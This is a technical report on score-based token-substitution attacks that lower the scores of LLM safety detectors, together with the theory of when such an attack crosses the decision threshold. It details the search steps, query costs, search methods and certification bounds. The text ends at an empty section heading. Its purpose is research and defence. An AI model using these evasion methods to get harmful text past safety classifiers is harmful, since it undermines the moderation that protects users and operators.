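# Black-box token substitution by coordinate ascent against LLM safety scores, and when it crosses a decision threshold

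## Safety scores, decision thresholds and what the attacker can see

Operators of large language models often put a separate safety detector between the model and its users. The detector gives each text a safety score, which is higher the more harmful the text looks, and flags the text if the score reaches a fixed decision threshold. Black-box token substitution is an attack on such detectors. The attacker submits a harmful request, reads the score, replaces one token (a word or part of a word), keeps the replacement if the score falls, and then tries another. A search that changes one position at a time and keeps only improvements is called coordinate ascent, and here it maximizes the negative of the safety score. "Black-box" means that the attacker sees the detector's output but not its weights.

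An attack like this can lower a score a lot without changing the detector's decision, because that depends only on whether the score crosses the threshold. The size of the drop and the change of decision therefore need separate names.

### How a text gets its score

A trained classifier learns its scores from labelled examples. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a small one built on top of Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters. The classifier looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and runs the sequence through two recurrent layers. It then averages the results over all tokens and multiplies the average by a learned set of weights to produce a logit, a single number that can take any value. The detector flags the text when the logit is above zero. In Thapliyal's tests, harmful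 prompts mostly scored between +2 and +5, while harmless ones centred on about −1.5.

Other classifiers report a probability between 0 and 1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit z into a probability without losing information, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used several such detectors, including a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a text classifier with 86 million parameters, and Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. Larger guards such as Llama Guard 3 are language models trained to answer with a label. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) explains that the first output token of such a model is either "safe" or "unsafe", and that the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score.

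A prompted scorer needs no training. Leong sent general-purpose models such as gpt-4o-mini the instruction "Rate safety risk 0.0–1.0, reply with only a number" and flagged every text that scored 0.5 or more. A program has to read the score from the model's written reply, which can go wrong in ways that a classifier's output does not. Two of Leong's stored scores for harmless prompts were 5.0 and 1945.0. When Leong capped replies at 16 tokens, three reasoning models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and each returned empty replies to all 100 prompts. In an earlier screen, Leong's program had recorded such empty replies as 1.0, the highest possible risk score.

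Written scores also seem to separate harmful from harmless texts less finely than token probabilities do. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the two on safety and hallucination detection. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of negative cases, written scores detected an average of 15.5% of positive cases when the model reasoned first and 10% when it did not, and on several datasets they detected none.

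A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the text is harmful only if the detector is well calibrated, and a detector can classify well without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest guard models in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence estimates than their ranking would suggest. The attacker doesn't need calibration, because the search only needs a score that goes up and down. But calibration matters when comparing results across detectors, since a drop of 0.2 on one may not mean the same as a drop of 0.2 on another.

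### Margin, score reduction and threshold crossing

Write s(x) for the score of a text x and τ for the threshold. The detector flags x when s(x) ≥ τ. If x₀ is the original text and x* the lowest-scoring text that the attack reaches, then:

- the margin is s(x₀) − τ, the distance the score must fall before the text passes;
- the score reduction is s(x₀) − s(x*), the distance it does fall;
- a threshold crossing happens when s(x₀) ≥ τ and s(x*) < τ, which for a text flagged at the start is the same as a reduction larger than the margin.

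Suppose a text scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, so the margin is 0.4. The attack lowers the score by 0.3, or a third, to 0.6. The detector still flags the text because the reduction is smaller than the margin. If the text had started at 0.75, a reduction of 0.3 would have lowered its score to 0.45, and the detector would not have flagged it.

Percentages are a poor way to report such a result because they depend on the scale. An attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 removes a third of the probability but more than four fifths of the logit, which falls from about 2.20 to 0.41. Whether the score crosses the threshold does not depend on the scale, as long as the threshold is converted too.

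### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold means flagging fewer harmless texts but letting more harmful ones through. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows the same tradeoff in phishing detection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, a stricter calibration cut the false positive rate (the share of legitimate mail flagged) from 4.0% to 0.8%. The share of phishing mail caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%, so about twice as many phishing messages got through.

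Keeping false alarms low causes guard models to miss more harm when the harm is only implied. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) set thresholds for several guard models on 71 harmless robot instructions. At thresholds that flagged one or two of the 71, every guard missed between 50% and 90% of the runs with implied harm. At looser thresholds that flagged seven, the guards missed between 13% and 62%. Because the harmless set is so small, one or two high-scoring instructions determine each threshold, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is clear.

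Raising the threshold of Thapliyal's detector reduced false positives but also shrank the margin by which harmful prompts exceeded it. At a threshold of 0, the detector flagged 55.7% of the hard harmless prompts, such as legitimate questions about security or chemistry. Moving the threshold to 2.46 brought the reported false positive rate to 1.0% and left detection at 99.0%. (The two false positive rates may not share a denominator. The paper gives the number of hard harmless prompts as 50 in one place and 70 in another, and neither number allows a rate of exactly 1.0%.) A sample of 20 unmodified harmful prompts had a mean score of 3.68, so their average margin was 3.68 at the old threshold and would be 1.22 at the new one. An operator who makes this change to spare harmless users therefore also removes about two thirds of the average distance an attacker must cover, which detection rates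 on unattacked text don't measure.

The threshold τ can be chosen in several ways, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. One is the value that maximises the sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts passed (the Youden index). The other is a "pessimistic" value equal to the lowest score of any known harmful text. The pessimistic threshold catches every harmful text in the data used to set it, but the lowest-scoring one has a margin of zero, so any reduction in its score takes it below τ.

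A threshold's false positive rate also holds only for the traffic used to set it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tuned each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from one public collection of chats. On a second collection, filtered in the same way, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. A claim that a detector runs "at 1% false positives" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the traffic.

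Some detectors leave operators little room to trade recall for fewer false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one, leaving almost no scores in between at which to set a threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### What the attacker can see

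Research on text attacks classifies attackers by what they can see of the target. *Learning to Attack* (2020) uses four classes. A gradient-based attacker knows the model completely and can calculate how the output responds to each part of the input. A score-based attacker sees the model's numerical scores, a decision-based attacker sees only the final decision, and a blind attacker sees neither. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, further divides the score-based class by whether the interface returns scores for all classes or only the top few. This distinction disappears for a detector with two outcomes, since the probability of "safe" is one minus the probability of "unsafe".

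The attack is score-based, meaning the attacker can submit a text, read its score, change the text and submit it again. Thapliyal tested this attacker alongside a white-box attacker with access to the model's weights and gradients. The white-box attacker can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position from a single backward pass, while the score-based attacker has to try replacements to see their effect. Thapliyal's score-based attacker still needs some outside knowledge, in the form of a table of token embeddings, because it picks candidate tokens by their similarity to the current one.

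*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only inputs and outputs, and calls those who also see log probabilities "gray-box". In this report, we use "black-box" for any attacker without access to weights or gradients, and specify whether the attacker sees a score or only a verdict.

Seeing the score rather than only the verdict makes a large difference to a search that changes one token at a time. Suppose a text scores 0.4 above the threshold and the best single replacement lowers the score by 0.05. An attacker who sees the score can build on that improvement, but one who sees only the verdict gets "flagged" before and after it, and after each of the next several replacements, whether they help or not. *TextDecepter* (2020) notes that most text attacks begin by finding the words that matter, which is hard without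 scores or gradients, and that operators can easily hide the scores. Attacks that use only verdicts are called "hard-label" attacks. One described in *TextHacker* (2022) starts from a text with many random synonym substitutions and then tries to reduce the changes, so it approaches the threshold from the unflagged side.

An attacker may see something between a full score and a verdict. A prompted scorer that outputs scores in steps of 0.1 hides improvements smaller than that. A guard whose scores are nearly all close to zero or one gives the attacker little more than a verdict, unless the interface shows enough decimals to distinguish 0.9999 from 0.9998.

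Whether an attacker can see a safety score depends more on the interface than on the model behind it. *OpenGuardrails* claims that Qwen3Guard outputs only text labels and so leaves no score to adjust. But *Safety Reconstructed* measured how well Qwen3Guard's confidence matches its accuracy, which requires numerical confidence values. Whoever runs such a model can usually read the probability behind the label, but a customer who receives only the label cannot.

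### Two budgets

The query budget is the number of texts the attacker may submit for scoring. Suya and colleagues write that rate limits, the price of each query and the wish not to attract attention restrict this number in practice. They also describe an attacker with no query limit, who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware. The edit budget is the number or share of tokens the attacker may change, which limits how far the final text can stray from the original.

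Two of the attacks already mentioned had opposite limits on edits and queries. Thapliyal's score-based attacker could replace one token in each of ten steps, so at most ten tokens changed, but every step took many queries. Leong also tried an attack in which a language model rewrote a harmful prompt up to 20 times, with DeBERTa's score as feedback. This attack had a small query budget but no edit limit, since each rewrite could replace the entire wording.

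A success rate is hard to interpret without both the replacement budget and the query budget. Ten replacements are a light edit to a prompt of two hundred tokens, but they turn a prompt of fifteen tokens into a different sentence. Hong and colleagues argue more broadly that an attack's success rate is a property of the whole test configuration, including the query budget, and that comparisons between papers often ignore this.

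### When a crossing counts as a success

An attack crosses the threshold only if the detector flagged the text beforehand. Leong ran a gradient-based attack on DeBERTa with 100 prompts, and 49 ended below the threshold of 0.5. Two had started there, so the attack achieved 47 crossings. The same correction removes most of the apparent crossings in another of Leong's tests. Leong scored ten successful attack texts on four versions of a larger DeBERTa model, giving 40 text-classifier pairs. Fourteen pairs ended below 0.5, but in twelve of those the classifier had also passed the original prompt. The attack therefore crossed the threshold in two of the 28 pairs where the classifier had flagged the original prompt.

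The final text must also pass at the operator's threshold, with a real score. If a program treats empty replies as "safe", a text can pass without ever being rated by a model. Scores from prompted scorers can also vary between runs. Leong worked at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. At temperature 1.0, scores for the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.11. An attacker who submits hundreds of variants and keeps the lowest score will sometimes keep one that is low by chance, so a final score of 0.47 should be measured again before it counts.

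Finally, the text must still carry the harmful request. Suya and colleagues note that the image attacks they surveyed assume the true label stays the same, which is reasonable when the change to each pixel is invisible. But replacing a word can change the label. If the search replaces the one verb that made a request dangerous, the score falls because the text has become harmless, and the detector correctly lets it pass. Hong and colleagues found a related problem in attacks on language models themselves, where a low success rate sometimes meant that the model could no longer carry out the altered request. A low score from the attacked detector doesn't show whether the request survived, so a person or an independent judge has to assess the final text. Studies of word substitution differ a good deal in how seriously they take this.

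## How the search works and how many queries it needs

The attacker wants the lowest-scoring text within the edit budget. Let the original text x have n tokens, and let Bᵢ be a list of candidate replacements for the token at position i. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise s(x′), where each token x′ᵢ is either the original xᵢ or a member of Bᵢ, and x′ differs from x in at most m positions.

*Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states the same problem for detectors of machine-written text. It sets m to a fixed share of the tokens and uses a second language model to supply the candidates. The candidate lists matter as much as the search. Longer and looser lists allow more low-scoring texts, but also more texts that no longer carry the original request.

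A search that lowers a score is called ascent because optimisation papers mostly describe it as maximising −s(x′), or 1 − s(x′) when the score is a probability.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best set of substitutions is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Attackers therefore use searches that find a good solution but don't guarantee the best one.

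### One round of the search

Thapliyal's score-based attack repeats three steps:

1. Delete each token in turn, submit the shortened text, and note how far the score falls. Choose the position where it falls furthest.
2. Find the 15 tokens in the vocabulary whose embeddings are most similar to the token at that position. Put each one in its place and submit the result.
3. Keep the best of the 15 if it scores lower than the current text. Otherwise leave the text as it was.

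The next round starts from the new text, and the search ends when nothing lowers the score or when a budget runs out.

The deletion step measures how much each token contributes to the score, but it doesn't show whether a replacement would contribute less. A token can contribute a lot while all its near neighbours contribute just as much. If no candidate at the top-ranked position improves the score and the scorer gives repeatable results, another round will produce the same ranking and fail again. To continue, the attacker has to try the second-ranked position, then the third, and so on. The attacker can conclude that no single candidate replacement helps only after trying the candidates at every position.

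### Counting the queries

For a text of 20 tokens with 15 candidates for each, one round takes 20 queries for the deletions and 15 for the candidates, or 35 in all. The first round needs one extra query to score the starting text, but in later rounds the attacker already knows the current text's score from the round before. A more thorough search skips the ranking and tries every candidate at every position, which takes 20 × 15 = 300 queries a round.

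| Search | Queries per round | Queries for ten replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the positions once, then work down the list | 15, after 20 for the ranking | 170 |
| Rank again in every round | 35 | 350 |
| Try every single replacement | 300 | 3,000 |
| Try every combination of up to ten replacements | – | about 10¹⁷ |

The figures assume that every round finds an improvement. With no edit budget, each of the 20 positions has 16 options (the original token and 15 candidates), so there are 16²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the general count for W words with T substitutes each as (T + 1)^W − 1, subtracting 1 to exclude the original text.

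Longer texts take more queries per round. At 200 tokens, a round with ranking takes 215 queries, 200 of them for deletions, while a round that tries every replacement takes 3,000. Longer texts may also need more replacements before the score crosses the threshold. Yoo and colleagues accordingly describe the number of queries as linear in the length of the text for ranking once and quadratic for trying every replacement.

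### A worked example

Suppose a scorer adds a fixed amount for each word in a text and flags the text if the total reaches 0.5. The text is "purple lantern beside the river".

| Word | Amount | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| purple | 0.30 | violet 0.22, mauve 0.15 |
| lantern | 0.25 | torch 0.18, lamp 0.08 |
| beside | 0.05 | by 0.05, near 0.04 |
| the | 0.00 | none |
| river | 0.20 | brook 0.16, stream 0.12 |

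The text scores 0.80, a margin of 0.30 over the threshold. Deleting "purple" lowers the score most, so the search tries the two candidates for that word. "Violet" lowers the score to 0.72 and "mauve" to 0.65, so the search keeps "mauve". In the second round, deleting "lantern" has the largest effect. "Torch" lowers the score to 0.58 and "lamp" to 0.48, which is below the threshold. The search has used 15 queries, including one for the original text, compared with the 81 needed to score every possible text.

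If limited to one edit, the same search would still have replaced "purple", which lowers the score by 0.15, even though replacing "lantern" with "lamp" lowers it by 0.17. Trying all eight single replacements would have found the better edit with one more query than the ranked round uses, so ranking has little benefit on a text this short.

When a score is additive, each replacement lowers it by the same amount whatever else has changed, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The best m replacements are the ones with the m largest reductions at different positions, and a search that tries every replacement finds them in m rounds. One detector that Thapliyal used for comparison is a logistic regression on the average of the token embeddings. Its logit is a sum of one contribution per token, divided by the number of tokens, plus a constant. Replacing tokens one for one doesn't change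 the number of tokens, so the logit stays additive. Most detectors don't have additive scores, because the effect of a word depends on its neighbours.

### When no single change helps

Suppose another invented scorer gives 0.8 to any text with at least one musical word and 0.3 to any text with none. The text is "violin concert tonight". Replacing only "violin" with "garden", or only "concert" with "party", leaves one musical word, so the score stays at 0.8. The search stops because neither replacement lowers the score, even though "garden party tonight" scores 0.3. The deletion ranking doesn't help, because deleting either word alone also leaves the score unchanged.

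The text is a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a stricter definition than the one for the basic search. Their search can replace a word, restore an original word, or switch one replacement for another, and a text is a local optimum only if none of these moves improves it. The extra moves let the search undo or change an early replacement that seemed good at first but later got in the way. They don't help with the violin, because at the start there are no replacements to undo or change.

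Testing changes in pairs would solve the problem but require many more queries. For 20 tokens with 15 candidates each, there are 190 pairs of positions and 225 ways to fill each pair, so one round takes 42,750 queries.

The acceptance rule sometimes determines whether a search gets stuck. In Yoo and colleagues' formulation, greedy search moves to the best new text even when that text is no better than the current one, and it never changes the same word twice. Such a search could move to "garden concert tonight" without improving the score and then find the second replacement. In a long text, though, dozens of other replacements would also leave the score at 0.8, so the search could not tell which one to choose. It can also end on a worse text than one it found earlier, so it makes sense only if the attacker saves the best text found.

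Lei and colleagues' method changes several words at once. It requires white-box access because it uses the gradient to pick up to five words per step, and it then tries combinations of replacements for them. On news articles, with at most 20% of the words changed, it succeeded against a convolutional classifier 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for a search that replaced one word at a time from the same lists. They attribute part of the gap to noise. The classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units at each query, which made the gain from one word hard to distinguish from random variation. An attacker facing a prompted scorer at a high temperature would have a similar difficulty.

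### When rounding hides the gains

Rounding the score can stop the search even when every replacement helps. Suppose the underlying score is 0.84, which the attacker sees as 0.8, and ten words each have a replacement that lowers the underlying score by 0.04. All ten would lower it to 0.44, which appears as 0.4 and is below a threshold of 0.5. But the search tests one replacement at a time, and each alone lowers the score only to 0.80, which still appears as 0.8, so the search rejects all ten. Two replacements would give 0.76, which also rounds to 0.8, so the visible score would change only after a third lowered the underlying score to 0.72.

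Accepting ties keeps such a search moving but gives it no direction, because a small rise in the underlying score looks the same as a small fall. Reporting the score to more decimal places would help here, but not with the violin, where there was no smaller difference to show.

Leong ran a substitution test for 500 steps against a prompted scorer and saw something like a plateau. In nine of ten runs, all the improvement came in the first 50 steps. The tenth improved once more after that, from 1.0 to 0.9. Leong calls the landscape "discrete and saturating". Coarse scores would produce this pattern, but so would a scorer whose output hardly depends on individual words, and the test doesn't show which is the cause.

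### When greedy search has a guarantee

Searches that take the best available step each time are greedy. There is a well-known condition under which they come provably close to the best solution. Write f(S) for the reduction that the attacker obtains from a set S of changes. The function f is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y and any further change e,

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

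A function f is submodular if a change never gains more after other changes than it would have gained before them. Lei and colleagues show that if f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value within the edit budget. If the best ten replacements could lower a score by 0.5, greedy search would lower it by at least 0.316. If the score had to fall by 0.4 to cross the threshold, those ten replacements would cross it, but greedy search could still fall short.

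The search covered by the guarantee also differs slightly from the one above. Lei and colleagues define f for a set of positions as the result of the best combination of candidates at those positions. A search that never revises earlier replacements only approximates this.

The violin example is not submodular, since the first replacement gains nothing and the second gains 0.5. Lei and colleagues prove that two kinds of neural network are, under narrow conditions:

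- A convolutional network, which scans the text in windows of a few words and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. The windows must not overlap, every filter must count in favour of the attacker's target label or not at all, and every replacement must leave each filter's response at least as strong as before.
- A recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises but never steepens.

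The condition on the filters is a serious restriction for safety scores. The attacker's target label is "safe", so a filter that responds to harmful wording counts against that label and breaks the condition. As in the violin case, the score stays high until the last strong cue has gone. The theorem does not even cover the recurrent classifier that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments, which has 512 hidden units instead of one.

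Liu and colleagues tested the condition on 300 texts, 100 from each of three datasets, and found that only one text had a submodular objective. They also give an example from a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. One replacement raised the probability of the target label by 2.92 millionths on its own, but by 4.77 millionths after another word had changed.

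That count of one in 300 is weaker evidence against greedy search than it seems, because submodularity depends on the scale of the score. If a detector has an additive logit and each of four replacements lowers it by 1, from 4 to 0, the probability falls by 0.029, 0.072, 0.150 and then 0.231. The gains grow, so the objective is not submodular in probabilities, but greedy search still finds the best replacements because it ranks them in the same order on either scale. Some of the 299 failures may be harmless for this reason. The worked BERT case isn't one of them, because its second gain is still larger than its first after conversion to logits (about 0.165 versus 0.113).

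Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for their own search that does not require submodularity. If the objective is submodular and some position has more than two candidates, any local optimum achieves at least half of the best value. If the objective is not submodular, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on how badly submodularity fails, multiplied by a count of interacting changes. With 300 candidates in total, and ten replacements each in the local optimum and the best solution with none in common, this count is almost 2,900. A violation of only 0.001 then loosens the bound by more than 2.8, which makes the guarantee meaningless because the objective cannot exceed 1. How well greedy search works on realistic detectors therefore has to be tested experimentally.

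### Greedy, beam, genetic and random search

Yoo and colleagues compared the main search methods on the same candidate lists, which earlier papers often had not done. They attacked BERT and an older recurrent classifier on two tasks, classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. An attack succeeded when it changed the predicted label, which for a classifier with two labels means moving a label's probability across 0.5.

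Beam search works like greedy search but keeps the best b texts at each step instead of one. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of altered texts, here 60, and combines the better ones over up to 20 generations. Particle swarm optimisation also uses 60 texts, and moves each towards its own best earlier version and the best version found across the group. The random method visits the positions in random order but still picks the best candidate at each, so it tests only whether ranking the positions justifies the queries the ranking uses.

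The table gives their results for BERT with candidates from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. Query counts are averages per successful attack. The share of words changed covers only texts that every method attacked successfully.

| Method | Long reviews: success | Queries | Words changed | Short reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 53.4% | 24 |
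| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy, every replacement | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Search methods that use more queries usually succeed more often, but on long texts they need many more queries to do so. The genetic algorithm is the exception, since across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate list, it used more queries than beam search in 11 but succeeded more often in only one.

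How much ranking by deletion helps depends on the candidates. In this table, it uses twice as many queries as a random order on long reviews and raises success by less than half a percentage point. With candidates from HowNet, a database that groups words by shared units of meaning, the same ranking raised success on long reviews from 72.3% to 91.9% and queries from 279 to 364. Ranking by deletion, or by replacing each word with a blank "unknown" token, also did at least as well as ranking by gradients, which requires white-box access, in 12 of the 15 combinations.

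The column for words changed shows that greedy search changed about half as many words as ranking did. Greedy search looks for the best replacement anywhere in the text before each edit, so it suits an attacker with a tight edit budget, though a tight query budget favours ranking. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries, ranking led early on the review datasets, but greedy and beam search later overtook it. On the shorter sentence pairs, the queries used for ranking brought no advantage.

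Being able to undo replacements also helps. Liu and colleagues compared a search that can do this with five earlier methods in 26 settings, and it had the higher success rate in 25. On short film reviews with BERT, it succeeded in 92.9% of attacks with an average of 614 queries, while ranking by deletion succeeded in 78.6% with 128. On another set of film reviews, its success rate was nearly equal to that of particle swarm optimisation (89.6% and 89.4%), but it used 344 queries instead of 1,642. They counted any attack that changed more than a quarter of the words as a failure.

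Neither comparison included a safety detector. The methods should rank the same by number of queries on a safety score, since that ranking follows from how each method works. The success rates depend on the margins and the candidate lists, so there is no reason to expect the same rates on a safety score.

### Where the method came from

Word-substitution attacks grew out of a white-box method for changing single characters. *HotFlip* (2017) uses a classifier's gradient to estimate which single-character change would most increase the classifier's error, and beam search to find several changes that work well together. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), a beam search that keeps K texts for r steps needs on the order of K × r forward and backward passes.

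TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) finds important words without gradients by ranking them by the effect of deleting them. It takes replacements from word embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. BERT-Attack (2020) used BERT to generate replacements that would fit the surrounding sentence. Thapliyal describes two attacks on a safety classifier. The black-box attack ranks by deletion like TextFooler, but repeats the ranking in every round. The white-box attack applies HotFlip's estimate to whole tokens. It multiplies the difference between the new and old embeddings by the gradient at that position, then gets real scores for only the most promising replacements.

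## What theory says about when a lower score crosses the threshold

The searches in the previous section all find some reduction in the score, but not necessarily the largest one. Let R be the largest reduction available to the attacker: the starting score s(x₀) minus the lowest score of any text within the edit budget. A crossing exists if and only if

R > s(x₀) − τ,

which means that the largest available reduction exceeds the margin. R depends on the detector, the text, the candidate lists and the edit budget, but not on how the attacker searches.

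In the lantern example, the text started at 0.80 with a margin of 0.30. One edit can reduce the score by at most 0.17, so no search can cross the threshold. Two edits can reduce it by 0.32, which is enough. Replacing every word with its lowest-scoring candidate gives 0.41, so if the threshold were 0.35, this attacker could not cross it with any number of edits.

That scorer was additive, so R was easy to read from a table. For a real detector, listing every possible text to find R is infeasible. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight similar words for each word of a film review, and the median review still had 10³¹ possible versions. In practice, we have to bound R from above and below.

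A search gives the lower bound on R. If it finds a text that scores 0.25 less than the original, then R is at least 0.25, and a crossing exists if the margin is smaller than that. If the margin is larger, a better search might still find a crossing. A certificate gives the upper bound by proving that no allowed text lowers the score by more than some amount U. If U is no larger than the margin, no crossing exists. If U is larger, a crossing may or may not exist, because U may overestimate how far the score can fall.

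Jia and colleagues tested a convolutional classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 1,000 reviews, they used a genetic algorithm to search for substitutions that would change the label, and separately tried to prove that no combination of substitutions could change it.

| Training of the classifier | Still correct after the attack | Provably correct under every substitution |
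|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To minimise the provable worst case | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the classifier in the middle row, the true share of reviews that withstand every substitution could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. Researchers who ran only the attack would report the higher figure as the classifier's robustness. In the bottom row, the two bounds leave less than 1% of reviews undecided.

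### Why small changes near 1 can hide progress

Using probabilities instead of logits doesn't affect whether a crossing exists, but it greatly affects how close to the threshold an unfinished attack appears. As a probability approaches 1, the same change in logit moves it less. The table shows the effect of a replacement that lowers the logit by 1.0.

| Starting score | Starting logit | Score after the replacement | Fall in score | Logit drop needed to reach 0.5 |
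|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.595 | 0.205 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.973 | 0.017 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 9.21 |

The same replacement lowers a score of 0.80 to about 0.60 but a score of 0.99 only to about 0.97. If an attack on the text at 0.99 finds five such replacements in a row, the score falls to 0.973, 0.931, 0.831, 0.645 and then 0.400. After two replacements, the attack has covered 43% of the distance to the threshold in logits, but the score has fallen by only 0.06, so an observer might conclude that the detector is robust.

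Some tiny changes in a score near 1 are also small in logits, so treating them all as large would be a mistake. A fall from 0.9990 to 0.9989, for example, is only about 0.1 in logits. Converting the scores to logits shows which changes are large, provided the interface reports enough digits. A threshold τ becomes ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the form that *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses for its proofs, so a threshold of 0.9 becomes 2.20.

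Rounding can stall a search at any score, and it hides larger changes in the logit when the score is near 1. If a detector reports two decimal places, a score of 0.9999 appears as 1.00 until the logit falls by 3.9, from 9.21 to 5.29.

Many guard models do score most texts in this flat region. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard on one set of test prompts had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Those models are now old, but the reasoning guard described earlier, whose scores were nearly all zero or one, is a more extreme case from 2026. The 2024 study computes a guard's score from the two numbers that the model assigns to its label tokens, z(unsafe) and z(safe), as

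p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

The logit of this probability is z(unsafe) − z(safe). Anyone who runs the model can therefore read this unsaturated value directly instead of recovering it from a rounded probability.

Recalibrating such a guard changes how large the margin looks without making the text easier to attack. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides every logit by a constant. Dividing by 3 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.82, but the same texts remain above 0.5.

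### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is one way to compute the upper bound U. It needs the detector's weights, so the operator can use it but the black-box attacker cannot. For each word in the input, Jia and colleagues collect the embeddings of that word and all its allowed replacements, then record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These values define a box that contains every embedding the attacker could put at that position.

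The boxes then pass through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at its low end and each input with a negative weight is at its high end, and it is highest in the opposite case. Jia and colleagues derive similar rules for multiplication and for the softmax function used in attention. The final result is an interval for the logit. If the low end of that interval is above the threshold, no combination of replacements can move the logit across it.

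The interval always contains every score the attacker can reach, but it may also contain many that the attacker can't. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0), its only replacement has (0, 1), and the classifier adds the two coordinates. Both words give a total of 1, so the replacement doesn't change the score. But the box around them also contains the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which aren't embeddings of either word, so the interval for the total runs from 0 to 2.

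Each layer can add to this slack. Jia and colleagues could certify almost nothing on classifiers with standard training. They got useful bounds only by training the classifier to keep its intervals narrow. The training loss mixes the ordinary error with the worst error the interval allows, and the boxes grow from nothing to full size as training proceeds. This lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data two to four times slower. Checking the certificates afterwards took 5 seconds for the 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

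Giving every word the same embedding as its neighbours would make R exactly zero. Jia and colleagues tried grouping words this way, but neighbours have neighbours of their own, so 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Their error analysis shows that a high starting score guarantees little on its own. Among the reviews on which the attack fooled the standard classifier, 92% had started with more than 70% confidence in the right label. For the classifier with certified training, the figure was 14%. Limiting R made the margin informative, because after certified training the attack succeeded mostly on texts that had started close to the threshold.

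The certificate covers only substitutions from the lists built for the original text. Jia and colleagues did not let the attacker replace the same word twice, because repeated swaps drift away from the original meaning. Thapliyal's search has no such rule, so over several rounds it can reach words that no list for the original text would include. The certificate also does not cover insertions or deletions.

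Depth is the larger obstacle for safety detectors. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Guard models built on language models with billions of parameters have even more layers.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* checks only the last layer, which avoids the deep ones. It takes the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts, just before the final weighted sum, and draws boxes around them. The lowest logit in a box is at one corner, and a short formula gives it exactly. For all three classifiers tested (built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B), every configuration of boxes contained a point below the threshold.

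The certificate failed, but this doesn't show that an attack would succeed, because nobody knows whether any text produces the offending point. The paper acknowledges that it cannot turn such points back into text. The failure is also less surprising than it sounds, because a single box encloses all 10,000 toxic texts, and if just one of them scores below the threshold, the box contains a point below it. The paper's alternative fits bell-shaped distributions to the representations and computes how much of each lies above the threshold. It gives more encouraging figures of 55% to 90% at the balanced threshold, but these are averages over typical harmful texts and don't limit what an attacker could achieve by picking the worst one.

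### Randomised smoothing

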